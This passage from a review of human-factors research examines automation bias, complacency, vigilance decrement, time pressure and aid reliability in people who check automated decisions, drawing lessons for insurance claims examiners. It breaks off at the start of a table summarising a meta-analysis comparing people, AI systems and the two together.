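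Later researchers designed tasks in which the right amount of checking was known. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) gave people a simulated life-support system and an aid that diagnosed its faults. Confirming each diagnosis required a specific set of readings, so the experimenters could count how many of those readings a participant opened before acting. A participant who opened fewer than the full set was checking less than the task required, even if they happened to catch the errors.

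### Omissions and commissions in a simulated cockpit

Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied both kinds of error in the same session, and included people who had no automated aid. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They tracked a moving target with a joystick and had to press buttons in response to 100 events, in which a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on the map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding. It missed six events, and at six others it gave an instruction that contradicted the gauges or the map. The experimenters told participants that the aid could fail in either way and that the gauges and map were always right.

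People who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce (41%), while people without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same six (3%). In the six events where the aid gave wrong instructions, people followed it an average of 3.92 times (65%), and nearly a quarter followed it every time.

Despite this, the group with the aid did better overall, because the aid was right at the other 88 events and people without it often missed those. The figures allow a rough three-way comparison if we assume that an aid operating alone would carry out its own instructions.

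| Correct responses | Person alone | Person with aid | Aid alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 events where the aid was right | 71.9 | 83.0 | 88 |
| 6 events the aid did not announce | 5.8 | 3.6 | 0 |
| 6 events with a wrong instruction | 6.0 | 2.1 | 0 |
| All 100 events | 83.7 | 88.7 | 88 |

Adding a student to the aid gained less than one correct response per hundred events. The student caught 5.6 of the aid's 12 failures (47%) but mishandled 5 of the 88 events that the aid had handled correctly (5.6%). The first rate was a little over 8 times the second, and it had to be 7.3 times as high to break even. Most of the losses were probably slips and late responses, since students had little reason to reject an instruction that the gauges confirmed. Similar students working without the aid handled nearly all of the 12 events correctly. If the student and aid together had matched that performance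 on the 12 events and the aid's own record on the other 88, they would have handled close to 100 correctly.

Participants underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%, so blind faith in the aid does not explain their errors very well. Those who made more errors were more likely to agree that the aid let them "off-load" responsibility for the gauges and the map, which fits the attention account better. This correlation is only suggestive, because participants answered the questions after the task and may have been describing what they had just done.

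In Skitka's next experiment, adding a second crew member made no significant difference to omission or commission errors. The experiment compared 48 students who flew alone with 48 pairs in which both members were responsible for monitoring. Participants made on average 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of six. The co-pilot watched the same display as the pilot and also had to solve 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for navigation and radio work. The experiment did not test separate confirmation by two people, which the EU requires for some biometric matches.

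Neither telling participants that they must verify every instruction nor adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen significantly reduced errors. Explaining the two kinds of error in advance cut commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 but did not reduce omission errors. A person can remember to check an instruction when it appears, but has no reminder to check when the aid gives no instruction.

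Skitka's participants made more errors when the aid gave wrong advice than when it gave none, but they experienced both kinds of failure repeatedly and had been told to expect them. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) examined how people respond to an aid's first failure. Participants diagnosed faults in a simulated process-control plant with an aid that gave correct advice for several trials. Then, without warning, it gave one group no advice and another group wrong advice. A control group never had an aid. Both failures made diagnosis slower and less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. Participants who got no advice knew they had to work out the answer themselves, while many who got wrong advice did not look for another answer.

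This suggests that, for the insurer, a system that sometimes returns a claim without a recommendation is safer than one that always gives one, provided it withholds recommendations in the right cases.

### Experiments that change the load

Parasuraman's comparison between one task and three varies workload only crudely. The other experiment in the 1992 report varied it more finely. Participants did all three flight tasks by hand, then had the computer take over one for ten minutes, then took it back. When the computer took over steering or fuel, they responded faster to the gauges and somewhat more accurately, though the gain in accuracy fell just short of statistical significance. The benefit mostly disappeared with practice, presumably because the manual tasks had become easier. Each group had only six people, so the experiment could easily have missed small effects.

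In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe had twelve student pilots steer a cursor to keep it on target while a traffic display showed nearby aircraft and warned of possible collisions. They varied the difficulty of the steering and kept everything else the same. The warnings were right for 60 of every 80 aircraft, with ten misses and ten false alarms. Pilots responded more slowly to conflicts when the steering was unstable.

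Some alerts only distinguished conflict from no conflict, while others added a middle level for near misses. The extra level sped up responses when steering was easy but slowed them down when it was hard. Giving a reviewer more information can therefore help her when her workload is low but hinder her when it is high, at least if she has to interpret the information while doing something else.

In a second experiment, Wickens and Colcombe lowered the alarm's threshold so that it produced four false alarms for every miss. Pilots responded to alarms more slowly, but they steered better because they could ignore the traffic display while the alarm was silent.

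Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens also examined the trade-off between false alerts and misses in drone supervision. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues recorded where pilots looked as they flew a simulated drone, searched the ground for targets and monitored the aircraft's systems. One group had no aid for monitoring the systems, one had a perfect aid, and two had aids that were right 60% of the time, one prone to false alerts and the other to misses. In two experiments published in 2006, with 32 and 24 participants, Dixon and Wickens found that false alerts were associated with poorer handling of system failures, and misses with poorer performance on the other tasks. When an alarm misses failures, the pilot has to keep watching the instruments, which leaves less time to search for targets. Workload was high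 throughout these simulations, so they show how each kind of error affects a busy person, but not how much better that person would do with less work.

Lyell and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested the effect of load directly in a task much closer to case review and found that it made no difference to automation bias. They asked 120 medical students in their last two years of study to prescribe for patients in written scenarios. The software gave correct alerts, incorrect alerts or none. The scenarios were simple, simple with interruptions, or complex.

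When the software failed to flag a prescribing error, the share of students who missed it was 33 percentage points higher than with no software in simple scenarios and 27 points higher in complex ones. When the software raised a false alert, 66% of students accepted it in simple scenarios and 52% in complex ones. Neither complexity nor interruption had a significant effect on automation bias, though the bias was, if anything, lower in complex scenarios.

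In a second paper (2018), Lyell and colleagues examined the students' reported mental effort. Complex scenarios demanded more effort, so the manipulation had worked. But students who missed prescribing errors reported less effort than those who caught them. Lyell and colleagues concluded that the errors may come from too little effort on the task, and that their results challenge the idea that high load triggers automation bias.

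The two literatures conflict less than they appear to, because they involve different kinds of workload. A pilot in Parasuraman's simulator cannot watch the gauges and the target at once, so attention given to one task is lost to the other. A student with a complex prescription has more to think about, but it is all part of the same case, and thinking about it may bring her closer to the error. On this reading, an examiner who also answers the telephone is in the pilot's position, while one who has difficult claims and enough time for them is in the student's.

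### Long watches and rare errors

An examiner's attention can also fail when she has too little to do. During the Second World War, radar operators on long watches missed submarines that should have been visible on their screens, and the British psychologist Norman Mackworth set out to measure how detection declined over time. In his best-known experiment, published in 1948, people spent two hours watching a pointer that moved one step around a blank dial every second. Now and then it jumped two steps, and they had to press a key. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour, about 26% in the second, and slightly more after that, although the jumps remained just as frequent and easy to see.

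Researchers call this fall in detection over time the vigilance decrement. They have since found it in simulated cyber defence (Sawyer and colleagues, 2014), industrial process control (Small and colleagues, 2014) and the operation of partly automated trains (Rees and colleagues, 2017). It mainly affects people who watch a system run and step in when something looks wrong. An examiner who decides each claim is less prone to it, although a long run of correct recommendations may leave her with little more to do than watch.

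People can also miss more targets when targets are rare, even without a long watch. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to search cluttered images for a target and varied how many of the images contained one. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. Egglin and Feinstein (1996) found that detection of blood clots in the lung also varies with how common they are among the images, and Ethell and Manning (2001) found the same for wrist fractures.

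In later work, Wolfe's group attributed most of the effect to a change of criterion. When targets were rare, people became readier to say that an image was empty, so they missed more targets but raised fewer false alarms. This is partly reasonable. If 500 of 1,000 images contain a target, a 7% miss rate leaves 35 unfound, whereas if only ten do, a 30% miss rate leaves three, and trying to find those three could produce dozens of false alarms. But at an airport or in a cancer clinic, a missed target does far more harm than a false alarm, and searchers don't allow for this when they become readier to call an image empty.

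The finding matters for the insurer that buys a more accurate system. The earlier calculation held the examiner's catch rate and false override rate constant, but both will fall if she reacts as Wolfe's participants did. She will overturn a smaller share of the right decisions and catch a smaller share of the wrong ones, and review will move towards full automation without anyone deciding that it should.

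Shorter shifts might help with the decline over time, since Mackworth's participants did best in the first half hour. They would not help with the effect of rarity, because 1% of the decisions the examiner reviews would still be wrong.

### Does time pressure make people follow the aid?

The claims examiner's main difficulty is having less than a minute per claim. A hurried reviewer might accept more of the system's recommendations, which could even improve the results if the system is very good.

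In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) had participants look for targets in images from a simulated drone, with the help of an aid whose reliability the experimenters varied. People under time pressure depended on the aid more than people with more time to evaluate its recommendations. This greater dependence improved the joint performance of person and aid when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was unreliable. In related experiments by Rice and Keller, people who had enough time ignored a reliable aid so often that they did worse than the aid alone, while hurried people did as well as the aid or better. Time pressure might also have helped the quality inspectors in Douer and Meyer's study, who overruled an accurate warning light too often.

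Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, tested for this benefit and did not find it. Their participants searched X-ray images of luggage for weapons, with either 4.5 or 9 seconds for each bag. Some worked alone, some had a highly reliable aid and some had a poor one. When the aid gave its advice before the person looked at the bag, time pressure reduced performance just as much with an aid as without one. When the advice came after the person's own inspection, time pressure reduced performance only for those who had no aid. Time pressure never improved performance, and person and aid together mostly did worse than the aid alone. Salatino and colleagues point out in a summary of the work that the hurried participants agreed with many of the aid's wrong recommendations, so they were not simply ignoring it.

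The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether hurrying people helps when the aid is good. Invented figures show how both results could occur. If an aid is right 95% of the time, and a person with enough time catches 40% of its errors but overrides 5% of its right answers, their joint accuracy is about 92%. If a deadline makes her follow the aid almost always, so that she catches only 10% of its errors but overrides just 2% of its right answers, joint accuracy rises to nearly 94%. If the deadline only makes her less careful, so that she catches 10% of the errors and still overrides 5% of the right answers, it drops to 91%. She misses more errors in both cases, so the result depends on whether she also overrides fewer right answers.

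Under a deadline, people may give up checking and follow the aid if checking is slow, but keep judging for themselves, and do it badly, if a glance at the image feels like enough. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) partly tested this in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, where checking was slow. Their 45 novices saw each X-ray for a fifth of a second. The image then turned grey, and they had to uncover it with the mouse through a window about a sixteenth of its size. They had 5 or 10 seconds per bag and, in half of the trials, an aid that was right 85% of the time.

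Laborious checking did not produce the benefit that Rice and colleagues had found. Participants with less time detected threats less well, even with the aid, and uncovered less of the bag when it held no threat. The aid made performance worse overall, which Rieger and colleagues attribute to its moderate reliability. It was no better than the participants themselves, so following it more closely would have helped them little. The deadline itself also produced some misses, because a participant who did not answer in time was counted as having called the bag safe. Checking was equally laborious for every participant, so its effect can be judged only by comparison with Rice and colleagues' work, which used different tasks, images and aids.

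The gap between the aid's ability and the person's may be a better explanation, though it cannot be the whole one either. Later work on target detection suggests that time pressure helps only when the target is hard to find, which is when people do worst alone and have most to gain from advice. The guns and knives in the 2021 luggage images lay at easy angles with little covering them. But Rieger and Manzey's reliable aid mostly outperformed the joint decisions in 2020, so their participants had something to gain, and the deadline still did not help them. An experiment to settle this would have to vary the deadline, the effort of checking and the difficulty of the target together, with an aid clearly better than the person.

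Deadlines are not a reliable way for an employer to improve review. Where they did help, it was largely because they made people defer to a good system, and the insurer could get much the same result without the examiner.

### From students to professional reviewers

Most participants in these experiments were students or other novices with minutes or at most hours of practice. They took part for course credit or a few euros, and nobody suffered if they missed a fault. One would expect professionals to catch more faults, because they know what a normal case looks like, may lose their jobs over a bad mistake, and can sometimes ask a colleague.

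Other differences between the laboratory and real work make a reviewer on the job more likely to miss errors. Parasuraman's computer missed at least one fault in eight, and Skitka's aid failed on 12 events in 100. Deployed systems often have much lower failure rates, and Wolfe's results suggest that people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. The students also worked for a few hours at most, whereas someone who has seen a system perform well every day for two years has had much longer to learn that checking seems unnecessary.

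The little evidence on experts suggests that training and experience do not fully prevent complacency or automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from their review that complacency affects both experts and novices, and that practice alone does not eliminate it. Skitka mentions a companion study at NASA in which professional pilots flew a more realistic simulator in pairs and still showed automation bias. No pilots flew alone in that study, so it cannot show whether having a second pilot helped. Randomised experiments that gave professionals wrong AI advice, including one with pathologists working under time pressure, provide a stronger test.

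Differences between conditions in an experiment are more likely to carry over to the workplace than the rates themselves. When the same people catch faults by hand but miss them once a computer takes over, low ability is a poor explanation, and the result doesn't depend on their being students. Skitka's students missed 41% of the errors that their system failed to flag, but that gives an insurer no reason to expect the same rate from its examiners.

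The tasks also differ from case review. In both simulators, catching an error depended almost entirely on looking at the right gauge, where the problem was immediately obvious. When the claims examiner opens a medical file, she may find a letter that partly supports the system's decision, and she still has to decide how much weight to give it.

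## Laboratory studies of how informative the cues are

Other laboratory experiments vary how much a person can learn from the cues, which are of two kinds. One is the system's output, such as a recommendation to refuse a claim, which is informative if the system is usually right. The other is the reviewer's own evidence, such as the hospital's letter. Both help an examiner decide a claim, but only her own evidence helps her find the system's mistakes. If she knows only that the system is right 95% of the time, every recommendation has the same 5% chance of being wrong, and she has no reason to overrule one rather than another.

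A system that reports its confidence gives a reviewer a little more information, because she can start with the recommendations that have the lowest confidence. But if the system always picks the likelier of two answers and its confidence figures are accurate, even its lowest-confidence answers are right at least half the time. Low confidence is therefore a good reason to examine a case more closely, but not to change the decision without examining it.

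### Alarms that nobody can check

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, first studied people who had only the system's output. Fifty-six students ran a simulated chemical plant. They did mental arithmetic to order chemicals while containers of the finished product passed a control station. A red light meant an automatic test had found a container faulty, and a green light meant it had found no fault. The students could send each container for rework or let it pass, but could not inspect it.

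The test flagged 80% of the faulty containers and 40% of the good ones in every group. The researchers varied how common faulty containers were, so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of a group's alarms were true. A student who cannot tell true alarms from false ones gets the most right by acting on every alarm if more than half are true, and on none if fewer than half are.

When 70% or 90% of alarms were true, 16 of 21 students acted on nearly all of them. When half or fewer were true, 16 of 35 ignored nearly all, three acted on nearly all, and the other 16 acted on only some. Mixing the two responses lowers accuracy. In the group with 30% true alarms, the students who mixed acted on 47% of alarms on average. If they chose at random at that rate, they would be right about 51% of the time, compared with 70% if they ignored every alarm.

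Manzey and colleagues conclude that if operators cannot check alarms and more than half are true, a human in the loop is unnecessary and it is best to automate the response. If most alarms are false but missing a real fault would be much worse than acting on a false alarm, as in a power plant, they recommend binding orders on how to respond. An examiner who sees only the word "refuse" is in the same position as these students. If she overrules any recommendations, she will be choosing them blindly, and most of them will have been right.

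### Better aids, less efficient use

Most reviewers have some evidence of their own and must combine it with the system's. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, measured how well people do this. Participants judged whether blue or orange dots dominated an image. Each dot had a 52% chance of being the dominant colour, so the difference was hard to see. In half the main trials, an aid gave its answer before the image appeared. Participants were told that the aid was right 93% of the time.

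Across three experiments with a total of 113 people, participants were right about 84% of the time without the aid and about 90% of the time with it. The aid alone would have been right 93% of the time.

To see how much better participants could have done, Bartlett and McCarley used each person's unaided d′ and the aid's d′ of 3 to calculate the joint d′ that various strategies would produce. The table compares five of these predictions with what participants achieved.

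| Way of combining the two judgements | Predicted d′ minus actual d′, in the three experiments |
|---|---|
| Weight the full strength of each side's evidence by its quality | 0.97 to 1.06 |
| Use the aid's two-way answer with ideal cutoffs | 0.65 to 0.75 |
| Always follow whichever of the two is better alone | 0.24 to 0.37 |
| When they disagree, follow the aid 93% of the time | 0.08 to 0.16 |
| When they disagree, toss a coin | −0.31 to −0.23 |

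People did only a little better than if they had settled every disagreement with the aid by tossing a coin. Their results came closest to the fourth strategy, but they probably weren't using it, because they followed the aid much less consistently than it would have required. They moved their criterion toward the aid's answer, but only about half as far as the ideal contingent criterion model requires. In the third experiment, Bartlett and McCarley added points for correct answers, but this made no obvious difference.

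In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley (2021) had people do a signal detection task alone or with an automated aid that was right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The 85% and 96% aids improved people's performance, but the 60% aid did not. However, people came close to the best result possible with the 60% aid and fell far short of the best result possible with the 96% aid.

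This happens because people tend to give any aid too little weight. That barely hurts their performance with a poor aid, which they should almost ignore anyway, but hurts it a lot with a good one. *Leaving money on the table* (2026) found the same pattern among 127 people when it varied the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty. Participants fell furthest below the ideal with the most reliable aid and with the hardest task, when they had the most reason to follow the aid's advice.

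Its supplement, *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, gives a method for calculating how often a person with a given unaided d′ would be right if she used the ideal cutoff after each of the aid's answers. The next table applies this method to someone who is right 84% of the time alone. It also shows how often she would be right if she moved her cutoffs only half as far as she should.

| Errors per 1,000 decisions (calculated) | Aid alone | Person with aid, ideal cutoffs | Person with aid, half the ideal shift |
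|---|---|---|---|
| Aid right 60% of the time | 400 | 154 | 155 |
| Aid right 85% of the time | 150 | 93 | 107 |
| Aid right 96% of the time | 40 | 34 | 52 |

Working alone, the reviewer would make about 159 errors. Because she adjusts too little to the aid's accuracy, she makes one more error than the ideal with the 60% accurate aid and 18 more with the 96% accurate aid. With the more accurate aid, she does worse than full automation. She catches 58% of its mistakes but also overrides 3.6% of its correct answers, so her first rate is about 16 times her second. It would need to be 24 times as high to match full automation, because the aid is right 24 times as often as it is wrong.

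Changing how the aid's answer is shown does not seem to help much. In the 2017 experiments, people gained about as much from a plain "orange" or "blue" as from an answer that included a number for the strength of the evidence. Bartlett and McCarley (2019), in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence in an Aided Signal Detection Task*, found similar performance with raw values, likelihood ratios, confidence ratings, verbal expressions of confidence, and words combined with a visual scale. An insurer would therefore probably gain little from changing "refuse" to "refuse, 87% confident", at least if its examiners read the recommendation and then make up their own minds.

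*Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (McCarley, 2020) reports that pairs of human collaborators were substantially more efficient than a human with an aid. Two people can discuss a case, and each may take the other's doubts more seriously than a number on a screen.

### False alarms and misses

An aid prone to false alarms can be as accurate as one prone to misses. If compliance (acting on alarms) and reliance (trusting the aid when it gives no alarm) were independent, false alarms would make people slower to act on alarms without reducing their reliance, and misses would reduce their reliance without making them slower to act on alarms.

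Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. The students kept a moving target centred with a joystick while monitoring a gauge whose safe range changed every 30 seconds. Reading the gauge took some mental arithmetic. A failure occurred in half the trials. One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had aids that were right in 48 of 80 trials, or 60%. One gave 32 false alarms and missed no failures, and the other missed 32 failures and gave no false alarms. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

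| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d′ for detecting failures | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Response time, all failures (seconds) | 0.82 | 0.42 | 1.91 | 0.88 |
| Response time after a true alarm (seconds) | – | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |
| Share of the aid's errors that students accepted | – | – | 35% | 5% |

The miss-prone aid had the predicted effect. Students responded to its alarms as fast as to those of the perfect aid, so the misses did not reduce compliance. But when it was correctly silent, they agreed with it only 82% of the time, compared with 92% for the false-alarm-prone aid. They also steered worse than students with the perfect aid because they kept looking at the gauge.

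The false-alarm-prone aid reduced compliance, as expected. Students took four times as long to respond to its true alarms, presumably because they were checking them. It also reduced reliance, although it never missed a failure, so students could safely have ignored the gauge until an alarm sounded. They steered worse than students with the perfect aid even in trials with no alarms or failures.

Dixon and colleagues offer three possible reasons. Frequent alarms may be distracting. False alarms are easier to notice than misses, so they might damage people's general trust in the aid, including when it is silent. Or students may have been glancing at the gauge in advance so they could judge the next alarm faster, though their slow responses don't fit this explanation well.

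Later results make the extra harm from false alarms less certain. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (Bartlett, 2018) used a simulated baggage-screening task and found no evidence that false alarms from an aid that was right 95% of the time did more harm than misses. Manzey and colleagues also found no sign that false alarms reduced reliance, but they measured reliance by whether people clicked on something, while Dixon and colleagues could detect stray glances from worse steering. The students in Dixon's study also got false alarms in four out of five normal trials, which may be enough to make anyone distrust a system.

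The rates at which Dixon's students agreed with the aid imply that they were right in about 82% of trials with the false-alarm-prone aid and about 89% with the miss-prone one. Either aid alone would have been right in 60%, so review was much more accurate than full automation. But students with no aid detected failures better than those with the false-alarm-prone aid, who had good evidence of their own but found it harder to use because of the constant wrong alarms.

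### When a weak aid helps

An aid that was 60% reliable had no effect on people judging coloured dots and harmed the performance of people reading a gauge, but Wickens, Dixon and Johnson (2006), in *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, found a task in which such an aid helped. Operators of a simulated unmanned aircraft searched for military targets with an automatic detector while also doing a second task. The targets were very hard to find, and a detector that was only 60% reliable improved the operators' performance. However, when operators directed their attention to a detector prone to false alarms, the human and machine together performed worse.

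The likely explanation is that an aid's value depends on how its information compares with the person's own. Ideal use of an independent aid that is right 60% of the time adds about half a percentage point to the accuracy of someone who is right 84% of the time alone, but about three points for someone who is right 60% of the time. The level of reliability at which aids become useful therefore varies. The estimate from pooled studies is about 70%, but Xu, Ma and colleagues, in *Effects of System Reliability on Workload and Performance in Image Recognition Tasks*, put it at about 55% for people identifying types of vehicle.

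The people who gain most from the system's advice are also the least able to tell when it is wrong, which is awkward for an organisation that wants a check on its system.

### Checking alarms under load

In their other three experiments, Manzey and colleagues let people check the evidence behind an alarm. Eighty students ran the same chemical plant, but could now open a heat image that showed with certainty whether a container was faulty. Each check took about eight seconds, during which they could not do the arithmetic.

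The students checked nearly everything when half the alarms were true, and they checked just as diligently when 90% were false. One would expect the most checking in the first group, since an alarm is least informative when it is equally likely to be true or false. Checking became less common than acting immediately only when 90% of the alarms were true. The students seemed more willing to act on a false alarm than to ignore a true one, although the experiment penalised both mistakes equally.

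Oddly, this led people to make better decisions when the alarms were less reliable. After an alarm, they were right 98% of the time when 10% of alarms were true and 87% of the time when 90% were true. In the second case, acting on every alarm would have been right 90% of the time, so review was slightly worse than full automation, even though the reviewers could get perfect evidence in eight seconds. They accepted many alarms without checking and must also have failed to act on some true ones. Checking also reduced output. In the groups where half or fewer of the alarms were true, students completed about 19% fewer chemical orders than students in the first experiment, who could not check.

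The researchers then made checking harder in two ways, each with 60 new students. In one experiment, a check required two readings and took about 14 seconds. Students checked a little less often, but the pattern stayed the same. In the other, a check took as long as before, but students had a third task, opening and closing valves to replace coolant. The extra task changed their behaviour much more. When 10% of alarms were true, they now ignored most of them, and when 70% were true, they acted on most without checking. They still checked most alarms when 30% or 50% were true.

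The extra task also reduced checks on green lights. When 7% of green lights were wrong, students checked about 40% of the green lights with two tasks and about 9% with three. A green light is like a claim that the insurer's system passes without a flag. An examiner who also has to answer the telephone may keep checking flagged claims but almost stop checking the others, which would let omission errors through.

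The last two experiments had only 12 students per group, so small differences between groups mean little. Acting on an alarm took a couple of clicks, whereas in a real plant it might take hours of work. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that this ease may have made people too ready to act without checking.

### Judging how reliable the system is

A reviewer needs some idea of how often the system is wrong to set a sensible criterion. In Manzey's experiment, students made 100 practice decisions and heard a buzzer after each wrong one. Most could then estimate the numbers of true alarms, false alarms and misses fairly closely. Claims examiners rarely get such immediate feedback on their decisions.

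*The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (*Human Factors*, 2026) examines whether people's estimates of a decision-support system's reliability depend on how much experience they have with it and how noticeable its errors are. It assesses users' sensitivity (here, whether their estimates rise and fall with the system's true reliability) and their calibration (whether the estimates match it).

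Both conditions matter. If a system errs on 2% of claims, an examiner who reviews 50 decisions has a 36% chance of encountering no errors. More experience would solve that problem, but only for errors she notices. Suppose the system errs on 5% of claims and she recognises 40% of the errors. However long she works with it, she will see it fail on about 2% of claims and conclude that it is right 98% of the time. She will then demand more evidence before overruling it and catch even fewer errors.

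The timing of a system's errors can also mislead a reviewer. Sanchez (2006), in *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid*, had people drive a simulated farm vehicle with an imperfect collision-warning system, and varied when its errors occurred. People judged the system less reliable if its errors were recent. Older adults took longer to adjust their behaviour to the system's characteristics. People with experience of farm vehicles were less likely to rely on the alarms than those without.

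A system can also get worse without any alert to its users. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* analyses an experiment in which 60 people used aids that started out 75% or 90% reliable and, in some conditions, lost 5% or 10% of reliability without warning. It tracks how many people had reported a change after 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 trials. Even a perfect observer would struggle to spot a small drop. An aid that falls from 90% to 85% reliability will make about 15 errors in the next 100 trials, but an unchanged aid would make at least 15 about 7% of the time by chance. An employer who pools results from many reviewers could detect the change much sooner than any one of them.

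### Errors that look plausible

In Manzey's plant, eight seconds of checking always revealed the truth. In Bartlett and McCarley's task, participants could look at the image for as long as they liked before answering, but they still got about 16% wrong when they worked alone. The image contained the information they needed, and a computer could have counted the dots, but people could not see it well enough.

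Wrong decisions in case review can be equally hard to see. A required field left blank is a strong cue for the examiner. But if the system attributes one patient's diagnosis to another and then writes a coherent summary of why the policy does not cover it, the file looks much like a correct refusal. Suppose the examiner reads the whole file and finds something suspicious in 30% of these wrong refusals and 20% of right ones. Her suspicion then has a diagnosticity of 1.5 (30% divided by 20%). If the system errs on 5% of claims, the diagnosticity would have to be 19 for a suspicious decision to be as likely wrong as right.

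Giving the reviewer 9.6 minutes instead of 58 seconds will help if she uses the extra time to get better evidence, for example by calling the hospital to confirm whose diagnosis it is. If she spends it rereading the same summary, she may become more confident without getting better at telling right refusals from wrong ones.

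## Pooled studies comparing people, machines and the two together

The experiments so far disagree partly because each tested one kind of aid in one kind of task. A meta-analysis combines many experiments to estimate an average effect and find the conditions that make it larger or smaller. Several meta-analyses cover people working with automation, but most compare people with and without an aid, and leave out full automation.

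### How reliable an aid must be to help

In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon pooled 35 data points from 20 studies to compare how people performed with and without alarms and other diagnostic aids. The benefit of an aid rose roughly linearly with its reliability, meaning how often it was right. Below about 70% reliability, people performed worse on average with an aid than without one. Reliability affected performance more when workload was high, and they concluded that busy people depended on an imperfect aid to protect their performance on other tasks.

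Participants in these studies could see all the raw data the aid used and knew it made mistakes, so they could have ignored a bad aid and done no worse than people without one. When the aid was less than 70% reliable, they apparently relied on it too much or lost time using it.

Wickens and Dixon compared only people working with an aid and people working without one, so the 70% figure can help an employer decide whether to give staff an aid, but not whether a system needs a reviewer.

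The threshold is also imprecise. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis more rigorously for the US Federal Aviation Administration, using 12 studies. They estimated the threshold at 65%, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 72%. This is close to the original estimate, but the interval is too wide to show whether an aid that is right half the time helps or harms. They found no reliable link between an aid's benefit and its hit rate, its false alarm rate or the share of its alarms that were true.

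The agency wanted to know whether its Conflict Probe, which warns air traffic controllers that two aircraft may come too close, was accurate enough to show to more of them. The answer depended on how Rein and colleagues calculated its reliability. When they counted as successes a large set of safe aircraft pairs that the software correctly did not flag, its reliability was above the top of the confidence interval. When they did not count any correct non-warnings, its reliability was below the bottom. Similarly, if 1% of insurance claims are fraudulent, software that never flags a claim is 99% reliable but catches no fraud.

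A later meta-analysis, Schuler's University of Michigan dissertation *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (2024), covers behaviour instead of performance, so it cannot confirm or correct the 70% figure. It pooled data on how often people followed an aid without checking it and how often they looked at other evidence first. People acted on more alarms without checking when a larger share of alarms were true, and they accepted the absence of an alarm without checking more often when it was more reliable. They checked more when the aid was worse. Missed problems may have increased checking more than false alarms did, but the difference was not statistically significant.

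### More automation, and what happens when it fails

Software can take over more or less of a job. For the insurer, it might fetch the relevant documents, point out that two dates conflict, recommend refusing the claim, or send the refusal letter. Linda Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two such degrees of automation. Many of the original papers reported too little data to calculate standard effect sizes, so Onnasch's team ranked the conditions within each experiment by automation and by performance, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of +1 means that more automation always went with better performance, and −1 means that it always went with worse performance.

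While the automation worked, performance improved as the degree of automation increased, with an average correlation of +0.51 across 16 studies. People also did somewhat better on their other tasks (+0.29) and reported slightly less workload (−0.24, just short of statistical significance). When the automation failed and people had to take over, those who had been getting more help from it did worse (−0.34, from nine studies). They also tended to understand the situation less well (−0.29).

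Onnasch and colleagues found the sharpest trade-off where automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six studies that covered this change, the degree of automation had a correlation of +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a breakdown, though the second figure appears to rest on only two of the six. If that figure is right, an examiner whose software flags conflicting dates will cope better with its failure than one whose software recommends refusal.

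The trade-off can favour more automation. Suppose it raises accuracy from 90% to 93% on the 99% of days when the system works, and lowers accuracy from 85% to 60% on the other 1%, when it fails. Overall accuracy rises from about 90% to nearly 93%. Less automation would be better only if an error during a failure did more than about twelve times as much harm as an error on a normal day.

Most of these experiments used students as participants. A breakdown is also easier to notice than a wrong recommendation, so the losses after a breakdown are evidence about handover and only indirectly about error detection.

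### People with AI against the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the meta-analysis most directly relevant to human review. It included only experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Each paper also had to report an original experiment in English, with enough statistical detail to calculate an effect. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. They contained 106 experiments and 370 effects, because many experiments tested several versions of the AI or measured performance in several ways.

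Vaccaro and colleagues express each effect as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the scores' standard deviation (a measure of how widely they vary). A g of −0.23 means a loss of 2.3 percentage points if participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points, but less than half a point if the standard deviation is 2. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Using g allows accuracy to be pooled with other scores, such as the quality of a written summary, but nobody can convert a pooled g into errors per 1,000 claims or enter it in the break-even condition.

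On average, people with AI did better than people alone (+0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (−0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The second result attracted most of the attention. Only a supplementary comparison, with the AI alone, corresponds to full automation.

| Effect of combining person and AI (Hedges' g) | Number of effects | Against person alone | Against AI alone | Against the better of the two |
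|---|---|---|---|---|
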